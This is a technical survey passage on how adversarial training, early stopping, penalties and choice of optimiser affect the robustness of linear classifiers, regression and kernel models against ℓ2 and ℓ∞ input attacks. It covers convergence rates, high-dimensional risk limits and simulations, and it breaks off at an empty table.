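Because the ℓ2 norm is its own dual, a Euclidean attack of radius r reduces the margin of every unit-norm separator by r. The separator with the largest margin therefore also has the largest robust margin, and adversarial training at any radius below r_max converges to the same separator as ordinary gradient descent. Similarly, in regression, Euclidean adversarial training below the interpolation threshold gave the same model as gradient descent run to convergence.

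Clean and adversarial training converge to the same direction, but at different speeds. Li and colleagues show that in adversarial training the part of w perpendicular to this direction stays bounded, while the norm of w grows at least as fast as (log t)/(γ₂ − r), where γ₂ is the largest ordinary margin. At a fixed radius r, this speeds up convergence only by a constant factor. The paper obtains a much larger gain by setting r closer to γ₂ for longer training runs. After T steps, the error in the direction is then of order 1/√T up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/log T for clean training.

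In an experiment on four points in the plane, with γ₂ = 1 and radius r = 0.95, gradient descent approached the common limit direction much faster over 25,000 steps with adversarial training than without it. But this radius is chosen to speed up the optimisation and need not match any expected attack. Choosing it requires knowing γ₂, and a support vector solver that computes γ₂ also finds the limit direction.

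For Euclidean attacks, stopping gradient descent early never gives a larger robust margin on the training points than running it to the limit. On Li and colleagues' four points, the ordinary margin starts at 0.54 and approaches 1 during gradient descent, so stopping early leaves a smaller margin. These margins don't measure errors on new data.

### Two points under an ℓ∞ attack

For ℓ∞ attacks, the dual norm is ℓ1, which varies among weights of unit ℓ2 norm, so the limits with and without adversarial training can differ. On the four points above, however, both are (0, 1) at r = 0.5, so Li and colleagues' ℓ∞ experiment tests convergence but cannot show a difference between the methods.

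Feng and Paudice give an example in which the limits differ. The training points are (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both with label +1, and r = 1/4. If neither weight is negative, the attack lowers every feature by 1/4 and moves the points to (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4). For weights of unit norm, the robust margin is then a quarter of the first weight, so it is largest at (1, 0), where it equals 0.25. Ordinary gradient descent converges to (0.894, 0.447), which has a robust margin of 0.224.

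Early stopping cannot close this gap. The argument below is not from the paper. Each step of ordinary gradient descent adds positive multiples of the two points to the weights, whatever the step size. Weights that start at zero therefore stay in the cone between the points, where the second weight is at least half the first, so they never point in the direction (1, 0).

The first step weights both points equally and gives the direction (0.8, 0.6), which has a robust margin of 0.20. Later steps give more weight to the first point, which has the lower score, and the robust margin rises towards 0.224. It never reaches 0.25, and stopping early only makes it smaller.

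At r = 1/4, both limits still classify both perturbed points correctly. The smallest ℓ∞ change that makes the model misclassify a training point is 0.417 for the limit of ordinary training and 0.5 for (1, 0). Against an attack of radius 0.45, ordinary training would misclassify the first perturbed point at every stopping time, while adversarial training at that radius would eventually classify both perturbed points correctly.

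The gap can be far larger in high dimensions. For example, a single training point might have one feature equal to 1 and 10,000 features equal to 0.01. Ordinary gradient descent reaches only multiples of this point, and an ℓ∞ change of about 0.02 flips the prediction. Feng and Paudice show that, for a single training point, the limit of adversarial training soft-thresholds the features at the training radius r. For any r from 0.01 up to 1, only the large feature keeps a weight, and the attacker needs a change of 1, about fifty times as much.

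### The paths before the limit

On the two-point example, gradient flow for the exponential loss has an exact solution, which is not taken from the paper. Dividing the speed of one weight by the speed of the other eliminates time and gives the two paths:

- ordinary training: w₁ = w₂ + 4 ln((e^(w₂/4) + 2)/3)
- adversarial training: w₁ = w₂ + 4(e^(w₂/4) − 1)

The table shows the robust margin along each path, with the loss summed over the two points.

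| Training time t | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | 0.200 | 0.224 |
| 100 | 0.206 | 0.234 |
| 10,000 | 0.211 | 0.242 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.214 | 0.245 |
| 10¹² | 0.219 | 0.248 |
| Limit | 0.224 | 0.250 |

In this example, adversarial training starts in the direction where ordinary training ends, because the perturbed points add up to (1/2, 1/4), which has the same direction as (0.894, 0.447). Every adversarially trained model therefore has a larger robust margin than every ordinarily trained one, regardless of when either is stopped. With finite steps, this holds only after a while, because an attack has no effect on a model with zero weights, so both methods take the same first step.

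### How slowly the directions converge

For ℓ∞ attacks, Li and colleagues proved that the distance to the limit direction falls at least as fast as 1/√(ln t), but only for step sizes that shrink exponentially with √d. Feng and Paudice allow any constant step size and improve the rate to (ln ln t)/(ln t). They split the weights into a part along the limit direction, which grows at least like (ln t)/γ, and a perpendicular part, which grows at most like ln ln t. Dividing the second bound by the first gives the rate.

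The rate cannot be improved in general, because the two-point example attains it. In that example, the first weight grows like 4 ln t and the second like 4 ln ln t, so the second weight's share of the total tends to zero even though the weight keeps growing. The ratio (ln ln t)/(ln t) is about 0.19 at a million steps and falls to 0.05 only after about 10³⁹ steps.

The factor ln ln t arises because the second feature of the first point in the example happens to equal the attack radius. At r = 0.3, the second weight would instead settle at 4 ln 4 ≈ 5.5, and the error would still fall extremely slowly, like 1/(ln t).

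Such slow convergence also occurs outside linear models. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network with two ReLU neurons (units that output zero for negative inputs) and two training points. Gradient descent eventually places the decision boundary midway between the points, the most robust position. But for almost every initialization that already classifies both points correctly, the distance from this position shrinks only like 1/(ln t).

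In practice, a trained classifier therefore stops well short of its limiting direction. The direction can still differ visibly from the limit at t = 10,000, so a theorem about the limit describes the trained model only roughly. In regression with unlimited data, by contrast, the weights approach their final values exponentially fast.

This weakens the result for Euclidean attacks in particular. Two methods with the same limit can give different models at every practical stopping time, and one may be much closer to the limit. The cone argument holds at every step, so it does not have this weakness. If the most robust direction lies outside the cone of the points y_i x_i, ordinary gradient descent from zero never reaches it.

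The limit theorems can be more relevant in practice if the algorithm converges faster. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite results for linear models in which normalised gradient descent, which takes larger steps as the loss falls, approaches the largest margin at a rate of 1/t. They warn that these steps can overshoot in nonlinear networks.

### Data sets on which adversarial training makes little progress

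The results so far concern the direction of the weights. Feng and Paudice show that the adversarial loss falls roughly like 1/t on any fixed separable data set. But the constant in this rate depends on the data, and no single bound holds for all data sets. For any attack radius r below 2 and any number of steps T above 64/r, they construct a data set on which, for every fixed step size, the adversarial loss after T steps is still above a positive constant that depends only on r.

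The data set has a single point, with one feature equal to 2 and 16T⁴ features equal to 1/(4T²). The small features are below the attack radius, so the robust limit gives them no weight. But gradient descent keeps overshooting zero, because the attack term pushes positive weights on these features below zero and the next steps push them back up. Each of these weights stays tiny, but together their ℓ1 norm is large enough for the attacker to cancel the benefit of the large feature. Bigger steps increase the swings, while smaller steps leave too little time for the weight on the large feature to grow.

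The constant in the theorem is weak. At r = 1 it is about 0.005, whereas a misclassified point has a logistic loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The proof gives a much stronger bound for long runs, because it shows that the signed score under attack is at most 16 ln(32rT³)/(rT) after T steps. At r = 1 and T = 1,000, this keeps the loss above 0.51. As T grows, the lower bound on the loss approaches 0.693, the loss of a model with zero weights.

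Feng and Paudice also prove that the loss on these data sets rises again infinitely often. Wu and colleagues (2024) showed that in ordinary training, by contrast, the loss falls at every step from some point on, and that a step size proportional to T can reduce it to roughly 1/T² after T steps.

These data sets are extreme, and at r = 1 the smallest one covered by the theorem has about 286 million features. Ordinary training doesn't produce a robust classifier on them either, because it only reaches weight vectors that are multiples of the training point. With T = 1,000, an ℓ∞ change of about one millionth would flip such a classifier's prediction.

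The fault also lies more with the algorithm than with the adversarial loss. Ribeiro and colleagues solve a smooth version of the problem by projected gradient descent. With (6.9, 0, …, 0) as the comparison point, the standard convergence bound for that method guarantees a loss of at most about 0.07 after 1,000 steps at r = 1, however many small features there are. I derived this bound from the general theory, and as far as I know no experiment has tested it on these data.

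### Matching the optimiser to the attack

Gradient descent tends towards solutions with a small ℓ2 norm because it uses that norm to measure the length of its steps. Steepest descent generalises it to other norms. Each step goes in the direction that lowers the loss fastest among all moves of the same length in the chosen norm. For the ℓ1 norm, this is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient.

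*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) extends the limit theorem to this family. With infinitely small steps and the exponential loss, adversarial training by steepest descent approaches the largest robust margin per unit of the algorithm's norm. The limit therefore has the smallest weights in that norm among models that classify every perturbed point correctly with a signed score of at least 1. The result holds for any starting weights and every ℓp attack that leaves the data separable.

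The theorem explains why Euclidean attacks are special for gradient descent. If the algorithm's norm is the dual of the attack's norm, the attack subtracts r from the margin of every unit-norm model, as in the Euclidean case. This leaves the ranking of the models unchanged, so ordinary and adversarial training maximise the same margin. For ℓ∞ attacks the matching algorithm is coordinate descent, and Tsilivis and colleagues note that it already converges to the largest ℓ∞ margin on clean data. They use it in their experiments to find r_max.

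On the two-point example, clean coordinate descent from zero reaches a robust margin of 0.25 in one step. The gradient for the first weight is always larger than that for the second, so only the first weight changes and the direction stays at (1, 0). Ordinary gradient descent never reaches this margin, and adversarial gradient descent only approaches it. The defender must know that the attack is ℓ∞ but doesn't need to know its radius.

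According to Tsilivis and colleagues, Faghri and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which ordinary training gives maximally robust classifiers. They also use known results on the implicit bias of convolutional networks to design an attack on the frequencies of an image.

The choice of algorithm stops mattering only at the largest training radii. Near r_max, the dual norm dominates the mixture for every algorithm, and Tsilivis and colleagues prove that all the largest-margin solutions coincide at r_max. At smaller radii, the choice can affect accuracy on new data as well as the margin on the training points. In their simulations, coordinate descent's average advantage over gradient descent in generalisation grew as the radius rose from zero to a quarter of r_max.

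Changing how the model represents its weights has a similar effect. A diagonal linear network writes each weight as w_j = a_j² − b_j² and runs gradient descent on a and b. It can represent exactly the same linear models as before. But the smallest value of a_j² + b_j² that produces a given w_j is |w_j|, so a small ℓ2 norm for a and b means a small ℓ1 norm for w. Tsilivis and colleagues use this to show that finding the smallest a and b that classify every perturbed point correctly is equivalent to finding the w with the smallest ℓ1 norm. (Their proposition says that the two problems have the same optimal value, but the values differ by a factor of 2.)

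The theorem behind this result assumes that the loss goes to zero and guarantees only a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum of the ℓ1 norm. In a non-convex problem, such a point need not be the global minimum, so the theorem does not quite prove that training finds the smallest ℓ1 norm. Tsilivis and colleagues acknowledge this and conjecture that the point is globally optimal.

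How soon the network shows this preference depends on its starting weights. If every a_j and b_j starts at α, gradient flow on clean data gives

w_j = 2α² sinh(4G_j)

where G_j is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to w_j, added up over time. A positive G_j pushes the weight up. On the two-point example, G₂ is about three quarters of G₁ early in training. With α = 0.01, the second weight is only about 0.10 by the time the first reaches 1, around t = 2.4, and the robust margin is already 0.249. With α = 1, the second weight is about 0.73 at the same stage, and the model is almost as exposed to the attack as one trained by ordinary gradient descent.

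## Risk with limited data: high-dimensional limits and convergence rates

A large margin on the training points does not guarantee a low error on new inputs. Two kinds of theory give the risk on new inputs when data are limited. One lets the number of features d and the number of training points n grow together, and the other keeps d fixed and describes how fast the risk falls as n grows.

In the proportional limit, d and n both go to infinity while d/n stays constant. With eight features per training point, the model does not recover w0, however large n becomes. But the randomness of the sample averages out, so the risk converges to a calculable number.

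### Interpolation without label noise

Donhauser and colleagues calculate this limit for ridge regression. The simplest case has uncorrelated Gaussian features of variance 1, ‖w0‖ = 1 and noiseless labels. Attacks are Euclidean and consistent (orthogonal to w0), so the true weights have an adversarial risk of 0. The zero model has a risk of 1.

Split the fitted weights into a part along w0 and a part orthogonal to it. Let P be the squared length of the orthogonal part, and let R be the standard risk, which is P plus the squared error along w0. Theorem 3.1 states that the adversarial risk converges to

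R + 2c0 r√(RP) + r²P

This is the Gaussian risk formula from the earlier sections, with √P replacing the norm of the weights, because an orthogonal attack can exploit only their orthogonal part.

The values of R and P depend on how evenly the method learns. Let s be an eigenvalue of the sample covariance XᵀX/n, and let u be the fraction of the true weight that the method leaves unlearned in that direction. As before, u is λ/(s + λ) for ridge and e^(−ts) for gradient flow. The mean of u over all eigenvalues is the error along w0, and the mean of u² is R. It follows that P is the variance of u. A method that shrank every direction equally would have no orthogonal part at all. (The paper writes the same quantities with the Stieltjes transform of the Marchenko–Pastur law, the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues.)

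The minimum-norm interpolator learns only the n directions that the training data span, so u is 0 for a share n/d of the directions and 1 for the rest. This gives R = 1 − n/d and P = (n/d)(1 − n/d). At d/n = 2 and r = 0.4, R is 0.5, P is 0.25 and the adversarial risk is about 0.766. At d/n = 8, R is 0.875, P is about 0.109 and the risk is about 1.090, which is worse than predicting zero. If the attacker can also move inputs along w0, the two risks rise to 0.899 and 1.106.

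The table compares the interpolator with oracle-tuned estimators that fit the training data less closely. The entries for gradient flow and the rescaled interpolator were calculated from the same formula and do not appear in the paper.

| Model | Adversarial risk at d/n = 2 | Adversarial risk at d/n = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero model | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.766 | 1.090 |
| Best stopped gradient flow | 0.761 | 0.999 |
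| Best ridge model | 0.746 | 0.999 |
| Interpolator times the best constant | 0.728 | 0.997 |

Avoiding interpolation helps in both columns, but at d/n = 8 it helps mainly because the tuned models have little predictive power. When d/n exceeds π/(2r²), about 9.8 at this radius, the best ridge penalty is infinite and the best model is zero.

Early stopping gains the least of the three. All features here have the same variance, so the sample eigenvalues differ only because of sampling noise. Learning the directions with large eigenvalues first only makes the shrinkage uneven, which increases P. Multiplying the interpolator by 0.75 does better at d/n = 2 because it shrinks all the learned directions equally. When the variances are unequal, learning in this order can help, as it did with unlimited data.

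### A proof for early stopping

Donhauser and colleagues prove their result for ridge. For early stopping, they provide simulations and leave a formal proof to future work. The nearest published proof is in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026), which assumes noisy labels and a fixed number of input dimensions, and lists growing dimension as an open problem.

A short argument, not taken from either paper, is enough for the noiseless case above. Late in training, gradient flow leaves a small fraction e^(−ts) unlearned in each direction that the data span. Let E₁ be the mean of these fractions over all d directions, counting directions outside the span as zero, and let E₂ be the mean of their squares.

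1. The standard risk exceeds the interpolator's by E₂.
2. The orthogonal part P is smaller than the interpolator's by 2(1 − n/d)E₁ + E₁² − E₂.
3. The nonzero eigenvalues stay above a positive number when d/n is greater than 1, so E₂ becomes negligible relative to E₁ as t grows.

Stopping at any sufficiently late time therefore lowers P by much more than it raises R, and the adversarial risk is strictly below the interpolator's for every positive r. This also explains why early stopping does not help without an attack, since it only raises the standard risk. The argument does not give the size of the gain, which is under 1% at d/n = 2.

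### Does adversarial training avoid interpolation?

Donhauser and colleagues remark that Euclidean adversarial training prevents a regression model from interpolating, so it acts much like ridge regression. By Ribeiro and colleagues' threshold, whether it prevents interpolation depends on the sample size. With noiseless labels and uncorrelated features, the threshold is about √(d/n − 1) divided by the largest absolute value among n standard Gaussian variables. That largest value grows like √(2 ln n), so the threshold tends to zero in the proportional limit, but extremely slowly.

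At n = 1,000, the threshold is about 0.3 for d/n = 2 and about 0.8 for d/n = 8. When d/n = 8, adversarial training at radius 0.4 therefore returns exactly the minimum-norm interpolator, whose risk is 1.09. Ordinary gradient descent with well-chosen early stopping has a lower risk in this case, but its risk is only slightly below that of the zero model.

Javanmard and colleagues analysed adversarial training with Gaussian features, noisy labels and Euclidean attacks in the proportional limit, where the sample size and dimension grow at a fixed ratio. The distance between the fitted and true weights and the norm of the fitted weights both converge to constants, which can be found by solving an optimisation problem in a few scalar variables. Substituting these constants into the noisy-label risk formula gives the standard and adversarial risks at each training radius, and therefore the exact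 trade-off between them as the radius varies.

Limited data change the start of this trade-off. With unlimited data, any positive training radius moves the model away from w0 and raises its standard risk. With noisy labels and more points than features, a small training radius lowers the standard risk instead. To first order in r, adversarial training shrinks the least-squares solution like a ridge penalty of

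r × (mean absolute residual) / ‖w‖₂

and this removes some of the noise that least squares has fitted. For n = 2d, σ = 0.5 and ‖w0‖ = 1, least squares has a standard risk of 0.25 above the noise floor. A direct calculation, again not from the paper, shows that this excess initially falls by about 0.005 for every 0.01 of training radius. The norm of the weights falls too, so the adversarial risk drops at every attack radius. Standard and adversarial risk conflict only at larger training radii.

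The same shrinkage matters most near d = n, where the minimum-norm interpolator fits noise with very large weights and its standard risk peaks sharply. Donhauser and colleagues note that Euclidean adversarial training flattens this peak, as ridge does. Extra features can still hurt. According to Peng and Yang's (2026) summary in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Javanmard and his co-authors found that the lowest risk without an attack occurs with more features than points, but that models with that many features no longer reach the minimum as attacks strengthen.

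### Fitting noise can be harmless or ruinous

An interpolator can fit noisy labels and still predict well, which is called benign overfitting. This requires many weak features that have little influence on new predictions and can absorb the label noise. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that in this regime the minimum-norm interpolator's standard risk tends to zero while its adversarial risk can be large, and they trace this vulnerability to the fitted noise.

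An example shows the mechanism. Take ten features of variance 1 that determine the answer, with ‖w0‖ = 1, and a million weak features with a total variance of 1 that have no influence on it. Let n = 1,000 and σ = 0.5. The training inputs are nearly orthogonal in the weak features, and storing the noise there takes weights with a squared norm of about

σ²n / (total variance of the weak features) = 250

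These weights add only about 0.00025 to the standard risk, because each weak feature has a variance of one millionth. But an attacker with a Euclidean radius of 0.1 can use them to shift the prediction by about 1.6. The interpolator's adversarial risk against the noise-free answer is about 2.6, compared with 1 for the zero model.

Early stopping removes almost all of the problem. Gradient flow learns the ten strong directions at a rate of about 1 and the directions that store noise at a rate of about 0.001. By t = 10 it has fitted nearly all of the signal but only about 1% of the noise, and its adversarial risk is about 0.02. Adversarial training at radius 0.1 would not interpolate these data either, because that radius is above Ribeiro and colleagues' threshold of about 0.009.

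In classification, overfitting can be harmless even under attack. Chen, Cao and Gu (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, study two classes centred at μ and −μ, with independent noise of constant size in every feature and a small fraction η of wrong labels. They require d to exceed a constant multiple of both n‖μ‖₂² and n² log n. Adversarial training then fits every wrong label, yet in the limit of long training its standard error rate is at most

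η + exp(−C((‖μ‖₂² − 4r‖μ‖∗) / ((C′ + r)√d))²)

where C and C′ are constants and ‖μ‖∗ is the dual norm of μ. Under the same conditions they also bound the adversarial risk. For a fixed number of points, the error approaches η when ‖μ‖₂ grows faster than d^(1/4), provided that r is not too large.

A classifier that gives every training point the same weight shows roughly why this works. Let n = 100, d = 1,000,000 and ‖μ‖₂ = 60, with 10% of the labels wrong. A training point's own noise adds about 1,000,000 to its signed score, while the other points can lower a wrongly labelled point's score by only about 290,000, so the classifier fits every label. A correctly labelled new point lies about 26 units from the boundary, give or take 1, so a Euclidean change of length 20 flips almost no predictions. An ℓ∞ change of about 0.033 per feature would flip half of them, because the weights are spread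 over a million features.

The total variance available for storing noise is 1 in the harmful regression example and 1,000,000 in the harmless classification example, so memorising a label requires far larger weights in the regression example. Chen and colleagues point out that their results are not directly comparable with those for the proportional limit, where d grows only as fast as n rather than n².

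### Adversarially trained classifiers also overfit

In high dimensions, a linear classifier can often separate all the perturbed training points. Adversarial training then converges to the classifier with the largest robust margin. Donhauser and colleagues show that this classifier can have a higher adversarial risk than one trained with the same attacks and a ridge penalty. They use ℓ∞ attacks and noiseless labels that depend on a single feature.

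The overfitting persists even when training uses consistent attacks, which never push an input across the true boundary. Inconsistent attacks push about 8% of the inputs across it at r = 0.1, and those points act like mislabelled data, but they don't fully explain the overfitting. Theorem 4.1 gives the limiting risks for both kinds of attack when the radius shrinks like 1/√d. Its formulas depend on the solution of a scalar optimisation problem. The advantage of the penalty was found by solving that problem numerically, and the theorem doesn't include a general inequality that establishes it.

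Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that the penalty makes the weights sparser. A large penalty keeps the weights small, which makes the logistic loss nearly linear, so training maximises the average signed score minus r‖w‖₁. The solution soft-thresholds the average of the vectors y_i x_i at r. With a small penalty, training maximises the smallest signed score. Because the training points are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, the weight vector needs a component along each one to raise every score, which makes it dense.

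With 1,000 points, 8,000 features and r = 0.1, the thresholding is very effective. The relevant feature has an average of about 0.80, and the averages of the others are random with a standard deviation of 0.032. Only about a dozen irrelevant features exceed the threshold, each by about 0.01, and the resulting classifier errs on roughly 2% of unchanged inputs. (This estimate is not from the paper.)

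Adversarial training therefore needs regularisation of its own, from either a penalty or early stopping. For early stopping, Donhauser and colleagues again offer simulations.

*Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Zou, Frei and Gu, 2021) proves a guarantee for adversarial training that stops after a limited number of steps. The guarantee holds even when labels are wrong in an arbitrary pattern, so the data need not be separable. Let OPT be the lowest error rate under attack that any linear classifier achieves. The proof tracks the distance from the current weights to a good reference model w*.

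1. While the adversarial training loss exceeds that of w* by more than ε, each step with a small enough step size reduces the squared distance to w* by at least ε times the step size.
2. Starting from zero, this can continue for at most ‖w*‖₂² / (ε × step size) steps, so some model within that many steps has a loss within ε of the reference.
3. That model is no further from w* than the starting point was, so its norm is bounded, and a low loss on the training points carries over to new data.

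For Euclidean attacks and inputs of length at most 1, the step size can be ε/16. With ‖w*‖₂ = 10 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee holds for at least one model from the first 160,000 steps. It does not identify which one or show that later models are worse, so choosing the stopping time would still require held-out data.

For well-spread inputs, such as Gaussian ones, the logistic loss gives an error rate under Euclidean attack of order √OPT, up to logarithmic factors. The square root arises because the loss of a wrongly labelled point grows with the scale of the weights. At scale ρ, wrongly labelled points add about ρ·OPT to the loss and correctly labelled points near the boundary add about 1/ρ, so the smallest total is of order √OPT. A sigmoid-shaped loss is bounded, so each wrongly labelled point adds at most a constant. Zou and colleagues obtain a rate of order OPT with this loss, but the training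 problem is no longer convex.

For ℓ∞ attacks, the logistic guarantee becomes d^(1/4)√OPT + d^(1/2)OPT. With 10,000 features and OPT = 1%, each term equals 1 before constants are included, so the bound is uninformative. At OPT = 0.01%, the terms sum to 0.11.

### Which norm to control

Early stopping and ridge limit the ℓ2 norm of the weights, while an ℓ∞ attacker exploits the ℓ1 norm. Bounds on the gap between training and test error indicate when this mismatch matters. They use the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2026) bounds this complexity under attack by the usual term for clean data plus r/(2√n) times the largest dual norm in the class.

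Tsilivis and colleagues used bounds of this kind in their earlier paper to show that the better norm depends on whether the weights and the inputs are sparse. The table illustrates their comparison with 10,000 features, where every nonzero weight or feature is 1 or −1 and a sparse vector has ten nonzero entries. Each class is just large enough to contain w0, and every entry in the table is to be divided by √n.

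| True weights | Inputs | Bound with the ℓ2 norm limited | Bound with the ℓ1 norm limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Dense | 316 + 158r | 45 + 5r |
| Dense | Dense | 10,000 + 5,000r | 44,500 + 5,000r |
| Dense | Sparse | 316 + 5,000r | 44,500 + 5,000r |

With sparse weights and dense inputs, limiting the ℓ1 norm gives a much smaller upper bound on error than limiting the ℓ2 norm, in both the clean-data and attack terms. With dense weights, limiting the ℓ2 norm gives the smaller clean-data term. The attack term is never larger under the ℓ1 limit, since ‖w0‖₁ is at most √d‖w0‖₂. A method with a larger upper bound can still have lower error.

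Vilucchio and colleagues also derive exact errors in the proportional limit for adversarially trained classifiers with uncorrelated Gaussian features. Besides the noise and the size of w0, the errors depend only on the fitted weights' overlap with w0, their ℓ2 norm and their dual norm. The error under attack is the sum of the standard error and a boundary error, which counts the points that the model classifies correctly until the attacker moves them. The damage from an attack depends on r‖w‖∗/‖w‖₂, so for ℓ∞ attacks a dense model is more exposed than a sparse one with the same standard error.

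When data are scarce and ℓ∞ attacks are strong, a tuned ℓ1 penalty outperforms a tuned ℓ2 penalty. As n/d tends to zero, the boundary error vanishes only for the ℓ1 penalty. The practical advantage in this limit is modest, because a classifier trained on almost no data is close to guessing, even though an attacker cannot make it worse.

When n = d and the penalty is λ times the sum of |w_j|^k, the best exponent k falls smoothly from 2 towards 1 as the attack radius grows, so neither ridge nor the Lasso penalty is best at intermediate radii. For Mahalanobis attacks, penalising the dual norm gives the lowest error among the penalties compared, and its advantage grows with the radius. All of these models are trained on attacked inputs, so even adversarial training at a known radius benefits from a further penalty in a suitable norm.

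Vilucchio and colleagues treat the penalty as equivalent to the stopping time of a matching algorithm. The equivalence is only approximate, as the table for d/n = 2 shows for ridge and gradient flow, but it suggests how early stopping might control another norm. Mirror descent replaces the Euclidean geometry of gradient descent with one defined by a chosen function called the potential. Wegel, Kur and Rebeschini (2025), in *Sharp Risk Bounds for Early-Stopping in Gaussian Linear Regression*, compare early-stopped mirror descent with least squares restricted to a convex set, such as the weights whose ℓ1 norm is below a limit. They give conditions on the potential under which some of the sharpest known bounds for constrained least squares also hold for the stopped method. In the ℓ1 case, their bound is the tightest known.

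Their theorems concern the mean squared error at the training inputs and involve no attack. Bounding the adversarial risk would also require bounds on the prediction error on new inputs and on the ℓ1 norm of the weights at the stopping time. These two bounds would give early stopping a guarantee against ℓ∞ attacks that plain gradient descent lacks.

### Rates for kernels and very wide networks

A minimax rate describes how fast the worst-case risk over a given class of true models falls with n under the best possible method. For linear regression with Gaussian features and Euclidean attacks, Peng and Yang (2025) credit Xing and colleagues (2021) with establishing this rate. Ridge attains it with a penalty that depends on the attack size. The similarity between ridge and gradient flow suggests the same rate for early stopping but does not prove it, because Ali and colleagues' bound for predictions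 on new inputs holds only on average over w0.

More is known for kernel methods. Suppose the input lies in a cube of fixed dimension d and the true function has smoothness β, roughly the number of derivatives it has. The best possible adversarial risk is then of order

r^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d))

The first term is the unavoidable change in the true function over a distance r, and the second is the usual rate without an attack.

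Peng and Yang (2026) consider fitted functions that must also pass through every noisy training point. Without an attack, this requirement does not change the optimal rate, because the fit can stay close to the true function almost everywhere and have a narrow spike at each data point. But an attacker can move an input onto a spike, so the lower bound for interpolators has an extra term, the expected square of the largest label noise among the training points within distance r of the input.

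With 1,000 points spread evenly over an interval of length 1 and r = 0.05, about 100 points lie within r of a typical input, and the largest squared noise among them averages nearly 8σ². With 10,000 points, about 1,000 lie within r, and the average rises to about 12σ². More data thus make an interpolator less robust, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. The bound applies to every interpolator, including those produced by adversarial training. It also applies to models that miss each label by up to δ, but only the noise in excess of δ counts, so a loose enough fit avoids this loss of robustness.

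Hou and colleagues prove a matching positive result for early stopping in neural networks so wide that the weights barely move during training. Such a network behaves like a model that is linear in its parameters, with features fixed at initialisation, and its kernel is the neural tangent kernel. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. By time t, gradient flow on unattacked data fits a fraction 1 − e^(−tκ/n) of the labels' component along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue κ, as in linear regression.

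For a true function of smoothness s greater than d/2, stopping at

t = n^((d + 1)/(2s + d))

attains the best possible rate under Euclidean attack. The stopping time depends on the smoothness of the truth but not on the attack radius, so up to a constant factor in the risk, the same stopped model is optimal against all radii. The proof shows that stopping at this time keeps the norm of the fitted function bounded, which limits how much the prediction can change over a distance r.

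The guarantee no longer holds if training continues to convergence. With Gaussian label noise, the adversarial risk of the minimum-norm interpolant is at least a constant times log(nr^d). This bound grows without limit whenever the number of training points within the attacker's reach does. Hou and colleagues show that the problem already occurs at any training time beyond n^(6/d + 1). They prove the same for a modified kernel whose interpolant does converge to the true function when there is no attack.

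With d = 5, s = 3 and n = 1,000, the recommended stopping time is about 43, and the proven harm begins at about 4,000,000. The theorems do not cover how the risk behaves between these times, and their unspecified constants could change both figures considerably.

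## Simulations and experiments on real data

Simulations can measure how much early stopping helps at realistic sample sizes, which can't be determined from rates with unspecified constants. For Gaussian data, the risk has a closed form, so it can be computed without a test set.

### Stopping adversarial training early

Donhauser and colleagues simulate a classification task with 1,000 training points and 8,000 independent Gaussian features of variance 1. Only the first feature determines the label. They train on ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.1 and evaluate on consistent attacks of the same size. In one experiment, they add a ridge penalty to the adversarial logistic loss and vary its weight. In another, they use no penalty and run gradient descent from zero for 500,000 steps. A sufficiently large penalty and early stopping both give clearly lower standard and adversarial risks than training to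 the limit.

Reducing the penalty keeps raising the risk well after the model has classified every attacked training point correctly. We therefore cannot detect the overfitting from accuracy on the training data, even when measured under attack.

The early models perform well because, with very small steps, training starts in the same direction as a model with a large ridge penalty. That model is the sparse, soft-thresholded classifier, which misclassifies about 2% of unchanged inputs. By a rough calculation, not taken from the paper, its error under consistent attack is just under 3%. If the attacker may also change the relevant feature, its error is about 9%, but the true classifier's error would then be 8%.

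The step size in the gradient descent run grew from 0.01 to about 10. Feng and Paudice showed that large steps can keep small weights away from zero, so the steps might have caused some of the late rise in risk. They are unlikely to be the main cause, because the ridge experiment used a convex solver and showed the same deterioration.

The simulation calculates the risks from the true distribution, so its best stopping time is an oracle one. The task also favours ℓ∞ training. If the label depended equally on all 8,000 features, an unrestricted attack of radius 0.1 could shift the true classifier's score by almost nine standard deviations. Early stopping could not make that task robustly solvable.

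Label errors can have a similar effect to early stopping. On simulated data of the same size, Donhauser and colleagues flip some of the training labels and train on consistent attacks without a penalty. Moderate label noise lowers the adversarial risk, because the model can no longer separate all the attacked points and so cannot reach the largest robust margin. A well-chosen ridge penalty still gives a lower risk at every noise level they try, so these results don't justify corrupting labels deliberately.

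Tsilivis and colleagues recount that Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) had already observed the same problem in deep networks. During adversarial training, the test error under attack first falls and then rises, while the training error under attack keeps falling. A network saved when its test error under attack is lowest therefore does better under attack than one trained to the end. The linear simulations reproduce this pattern without label noise or a nonlinear model.

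### Stopping ordinary training early on the same task

None of these experiments compares tuned early stopping of ordinary training with tuned adversarial training on the same data and under the same attack. An appendix by Donhauser and colleagues comes closest. They train logistic regression on unchanged inputs from the same kind of data and evaluate it against consistent ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.1. When there are more features than training points, the adversarial risk reaches its maximum, and even the best ridge penalty does not lower it.

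They do not report results for early stopping in this case, but we can calculate the outcome. Ordinary gradient descent always produces a weighted sum of the training points, and with 8,000 features such a sum has thousands of small weights on irrelevant features. After the first step, the attacker can already shift the score by about 6.9 times its standard deviation. Almost no input has a score that large, so the attacker can flip nearly every prediction. The weights remain dense for the rest of training, so stopping later doesn't help either.

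| Classifier with 1,000 points and 8,000 features | Standard error | Error under consistent ℓ∞ attack, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
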